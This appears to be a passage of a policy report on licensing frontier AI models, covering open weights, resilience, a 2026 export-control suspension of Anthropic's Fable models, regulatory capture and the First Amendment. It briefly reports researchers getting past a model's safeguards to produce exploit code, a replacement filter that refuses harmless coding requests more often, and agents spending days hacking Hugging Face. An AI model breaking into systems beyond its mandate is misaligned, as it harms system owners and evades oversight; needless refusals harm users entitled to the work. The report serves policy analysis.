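In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*, Amodei argues that open weights are riskier because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, rather than a ban. Critics have pointed out that Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain if open-weight rivals faced obstacles, though Amodei denies that this is the aim. His argument holds despite this conflict of interest,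 but the conflict is a reason to let someone else write the tests. The tests would have to cover open-weight models with their refusals removed, since an attacker would use that version.

Two practical limits remain. Courts haven't settled whether models count as speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would build free-speech protections into any licensing of weights either way. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from China, where an American check has no force. But China has its own reasons to act, and in October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws, as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The draft was still open for comment.

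### Building defences instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that nobody can recall an open-weight model and expect very capable models to stay widely available whatever governments do. They conclude that resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, should become central, and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

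Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no such bottleneck, and the best models are at most a few months ahead of the freely available ones. Maintaining that gap would take ever stricter controls on releases, and one cheaper way of training models could make all those controls useless. They also recall that in the 1990s the American government tried to stop the spread of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government gave up, and encryption now protects online banking.

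The best evidence offered for strengthening defenses instead of restricting access comes from cybersecurity. When worms began spreading across the internet, nobody restricted access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and released fixes faster. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to make it fail, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. They are free to download, and they have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders know their own systems best.

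The comparison with fuzzers is weaker for today's models. A fuzzer finds a flaw that a skilled person must still turn into an attack, while GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a defended network from start to finish. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition and think schools, hospitals and power grids will be in real danger. They add that the federal government isn't known for the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

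The second part of Anthropic's framework describes some of that work. Firms that make DNA to order would screen requests for dangerous sequences. Governments would monitor for unfamiliar pathogens, stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers and fund antivirals that work against many viruses. The national cybersecurity agency would prepare for 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as now and process each one in less than seven days. If a model lets attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw within two days, a utility that takes 30 days to install the repair is exposed for 28 days, while one that takes seven days is exposed for five. The framework also proposes a reserve of hard-to-replace equipment for electricity and water companies.

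The two camps agree that resilience is worth funding but disagree about whether it can replace a check before release, and much of that disagreement is about time. Anthropic says these defences take years to build. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. If checks lengthened that gap by six months, a water company could use the time to install overdue security fixes, but a five-year programme to stockpile respirators and improve the air in hospitals would be only a tenth further along.

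Kapoor and Narayanan are right that such a delay would be a poor substitute for the programme. But a check can also lead a developer to leave dangerous biological knowledge out of a model before anyone downloads it, and that benefit lasts until somebody puts the knowledge back. Resilience looks slowest in biology, too. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while even an exceptionally fast vaccine effort takes much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, all of which governments can currently control or monitor.

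So far, resilience measures offer the least protection against models that act on their own. Anthropic says its ideas on loss of control are less developed than those on biology and hacking. It lists ways to detect AI systems operating outside their developers' control, as well as infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. If that infrastructure existed, it would be the closest equivalent to a recall for copies that no developer can reach.

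## Whether government can be trusted to say no

Any law that lets officials block a model also gives them a way to hurt a company they dislike or protect one they favor. The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in June 2026 its government kept the newest models of two companies off the open market. Those weeks of restriction are the closest thing so far to a trial of licensing.

### What happened in the summer of 2026

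President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But like most executive orders, it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company couldn't have sued to hold the government to that limit.

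Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, only to a few organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern.

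The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes repeating the exercise with weaker models. Every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These are the company's own tests of a report that the public hasn't seen, but the government didn't publish any evidence against them.

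Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis for the directive is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets Commerce tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce often sends such letters about selling chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner. The directive was also poorly matched to the danger, because an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital could not.

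Commerce restored some American organisations' access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic didn't meet these commitments, so the arrangement was in substance a licence with conditions.

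On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it was "not our preferred long term model". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, then ran more tests. A source told Axios on 7 July that OpenAI had been cleared to launch, and the public launch followed two days later. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denies this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

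The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of it, citing people briefed on White House meetings about it. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. Several officials, rather than one office, share the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

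### Licensing without rules, or a fair emergency stop

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that nobody can check how officials use the power. It gives the hypothetical example of the White House secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

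Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, was just as hostile. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as unable to tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Ball also found it odd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China wanted to keep the models from Britain. If someone with his experience couldn't work out the reason for the directive, other companies were unlikely to learn from it what to avoid.

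The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks retaliation is likely whenever officials can hold back a model. The government's treatment of Anthropic supports this view. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The next month the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk." Cato also opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it thinks improvised approval is worse, because a formal regulator has to decide on technical grounds, give its reasons and allow appeals.

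The evidence for retaliation is mixed. Officials did not restrict other models that, by Anthropic's account, could do the same thing. But they also restrained OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with them, and the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Officials then lifted the controls in under three weeks. A published explanation would have resolved much of the doubt about their motives.

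Defenders of the directive argue first that the models are dangerous. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence services would misuse them, and on the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn, thought a company that kept calling its product a weapon should have expected the directive, because "eventually a government takes you at your word".

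This defence works for the first few days. In the invented example of a model that might help criminals break into company networks, the possible loss was $20 billion and a three-month delay cost $2 billion. At that rate a one-week stop would cost about $150 million, and would be worth ordering if the chance of danger were even 1 percent. On 12 June officials knew that someone had got past the safeguards on an unusually dangerous model, so a brief stop was reasonable. But Anthropic pointed out that evening that a rival's model could find the same flaws. Officials could have checked that within days, and after that the case for keeping Fable off the market was weak.

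### What a statute would have changed

The advantage of a statute over the improvised process isn't speed. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with an emergency power to halt models, would have let Commerce stop Fable just as abruptly. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary could have taken until 22 July to rule. The provisional order would have lapsed on 27 July, whereas the improvised process was over by 1 July.

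At the hearing, the Secretary would have had to show adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. Code that a small, older model could also write would hardly have met that test, and officials who knew they would have to defend the order might not have issued it. OpenAI could also have asked which section of the law required it to limit GPT-5.6 to 20 customers. The same rules would also have bound later officials. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim warns Trump's supporters that they won't like the government having this much discretion if Democrats win the presidency in 2028.

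The summer's events are weaker evidence on whether a licensing agency would refuse a powerful company when it should, since a government can be too harsh with one company and too lenient with another. In July OpenAI's agents spent days hacking Hugging Face, which was worse than anything in Amazon's report. The government issued no public order to stop, and the White House later settled for voluntary commitments.

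A statute does not guarantee independent officials either. Members of the CPSC and the NRC serve fixed terms, partly to protect them from presidential pressure. In 2025 Trump dismissed three of the CPSC's commissioners and one of the NRC's, and the Supreme Court let the CPSC dismissals take effect while the lawsuit over them continued. An AI law that relied on the regulator's independence would be vulnerable to similar dismissals.

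### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their regulator's rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic of this for months, and VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that he made the charge against Amodei's November plan for a federal law. Capture is plausible here because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. The worry extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

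Sacks's October complaint is the most specific. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he says that a bill written by Anthropic treats any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier, which would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about the threshold, since that much computing takes about 5.5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $11 million at $2 an hour, which many start-ups could afford. But Anthropic's published framework also sets a minimum for AI revenue or research spending, which would exclude nearly all of them. Sacks grants that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so part of the disagreement is about which companies the bill should cover.

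American aviation shows how much the grounds for refusal matter. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and judged whether the public needed another airline. It didn't admit a single new airline to the main routes in that time. The FAA, which judges only safety, had no comparable power to protect the existing airlines. Licensing AI models carries less risk of capture if the regulator may refuse a licence only because the model is dangerous.

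Refusing to legislate doesn't prevent capture either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all commented on a draft of the August framework, while most smaller developers never saw it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the framework published. Until it is, a start-up close to the frontier can't prepare for the threshold because it doesn't know what the threshold is.

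*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather have product liability discipline AI companies. Judges and juries are harder for companies to capture than an agency is. But liability deters least when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, which is the case Amodei's plan is meant to address. Both men have a stake in the outcome, since Amodei sells frontier models and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

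### Too few people who understand the models

CAISI, which did the testing that ended the GPT-5.6 restrictions, has a budget of $15 million a year. If each specialist cost $300,000 with equipment, that would pay for 50 people to cover every danger and every developer. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests to answer questions. In return for getting Fable back, Anthropic promised to give the government staff and computing power for testing. This help is useful, but an examiner who depends on a company's engineers and computers is badly placed to find problems the company missed.

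Funding is the easy part of regulating AI models. By law the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and industry fees supply nearly half of the FDA's. If five frontier developers shared a $100 million testing budget, each would pay $20 million, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $24 billion a year. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests show that a government laboratory can also attract the skilled staff it needs.

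Fees also put pressure on regulators to decide quickly. When Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992, the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a target date were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. But an AI regulator with 50 staff and 30 days to review a model would face the same pressure to approve it as the deadline approached.

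Having one office in charge would help. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries lead the work jointly, with no single department responsible. Amazon took its concern about software flaws to the Treasury because it knew Bessent was involved. A small company with the same information might not have known whom to call.

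### The First Amendment

American courts seldom let officials decide in advance what people may publish, a practice known as prior restraint. It is unsettled whether this protection covers AI models, and the closest precedent concerns export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a government licence to publish encryption code he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for review by a judge. The June directive had the same three faults. The 1999 ruling is not binding, however, because the court later withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules.

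There are good arguments on the other side. Programmers learn from each other by reading source code, but nobody reads a trillion model weights. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A rule against releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen looks similar. A federal judge had gone further in 1979, stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case six months later, after a newspaper had printed much the same information.

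A licence to sell a hosted model is probably the easiest to defend, since the government would be regulating a service rather than a publication. Licensing the release of weights is harder to defend. The greatest risk is that officials could attach conditions in private. The Center for American Progress fears secret demands about what a model may say, and points to Trump's order against "woke AI". Cato raises the same concern about any product that people use to express themselves. A company that accepts such a condition to get its model released has little reason to complain in public.

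The Supreme Court set out the requirements for lawful advance review in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's rule that a state board approve films before cinemas showed them. It held that the board must either approve a film quickly or go to court itself, where it must prove its case and a judge must decide promptly. An AI law with these safeguards would have a good chance of surviving even if courts decide that models are speech.

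### Where the safeguards already exist

No template contains every protection that was missing in June, but each protection already exists in at least one of them.

| Safeguard | The June directive | Template that has it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court enforcement | Commerce acted by letter | Product safety: the CPSC needs a judge to stop sales in an emergency | Time, while the product stays on sale |
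| Fixed grounds for refusal | No public standard | Pre-sale approval: the law lists the reasons for rejecting a drug, and the FDA must approve it if none applies | Misses dangers that nobody listed |
| Deadlines | None | Pre-sale approval: the FDA has 30 days to object to a drug trial | Rushed decisions |
| Published reasons | No details, even to Anthropic | Facility licensing: the NRC publishes its safety review and holds a hearing | May reveal weak points to attackers |
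| Equal treatment | Comparable models stayed on sale | Product safety: one standard binds every maker | A bad standard hurts everyone |

Court enforcement is the hardest of these to combine with a concentrated hazard. Anthropic's framework includes it as an option, under which the agency would go to court for its remedies. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, a hearing could come too late. The 1965 film ruling suggests a compromise in which the government may stop a model at once, but the order lapses unless the government defends it before a judge within, say, ten days. Under that limit, the 12 June order would have lapsed on 22 June unless Commerce had persuaded a judge, and Fable would have been back more than a week earlier than it was.

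The matter might have ended sooner if the law had fixed the grounds for withdrawing a model, for example by allowing withdrawal only if the model gave attackers materially more help than products already on sale. An afternoon with Haiku 4.5 would have shown whether the model met that test. But this standard loosens as models improve, because each release raises the baseline for the next. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would not loosen but would go out of date, so the legislature would have to let the regulator add to it through a public process.

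The government could have published its reasons without revealing Amazon's technique. It could have named the legal ground and the type of weakness, and shown the rest to a judge in a closed session, as the NRC does with plant security.

Equal treatment would affect the August framework as well as the June case. The framework reviews hosted models, which their developers can switch off overnight, but leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall. An even-handed rule would test both for the same abilities. It could also be stricter than expected. Anthropic argued in June that no developer could release anything if a narrow way around the safeguards were enough to withdraw a model, and a government bound to treat companies alike would have to choose between banning every model and dropping the standard.

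These protections would mean little if officials could still restrict a model under another law. A company could win a licence and receive an export-control letter the same day, under a 2018 Act that exempts such decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". It would also consider letting Congress overrule the president. The bills now before Congress mostly set out the new regulator's powers, but preventing a repeat of June's events would also require limits on the Commerce Department's existing powers.
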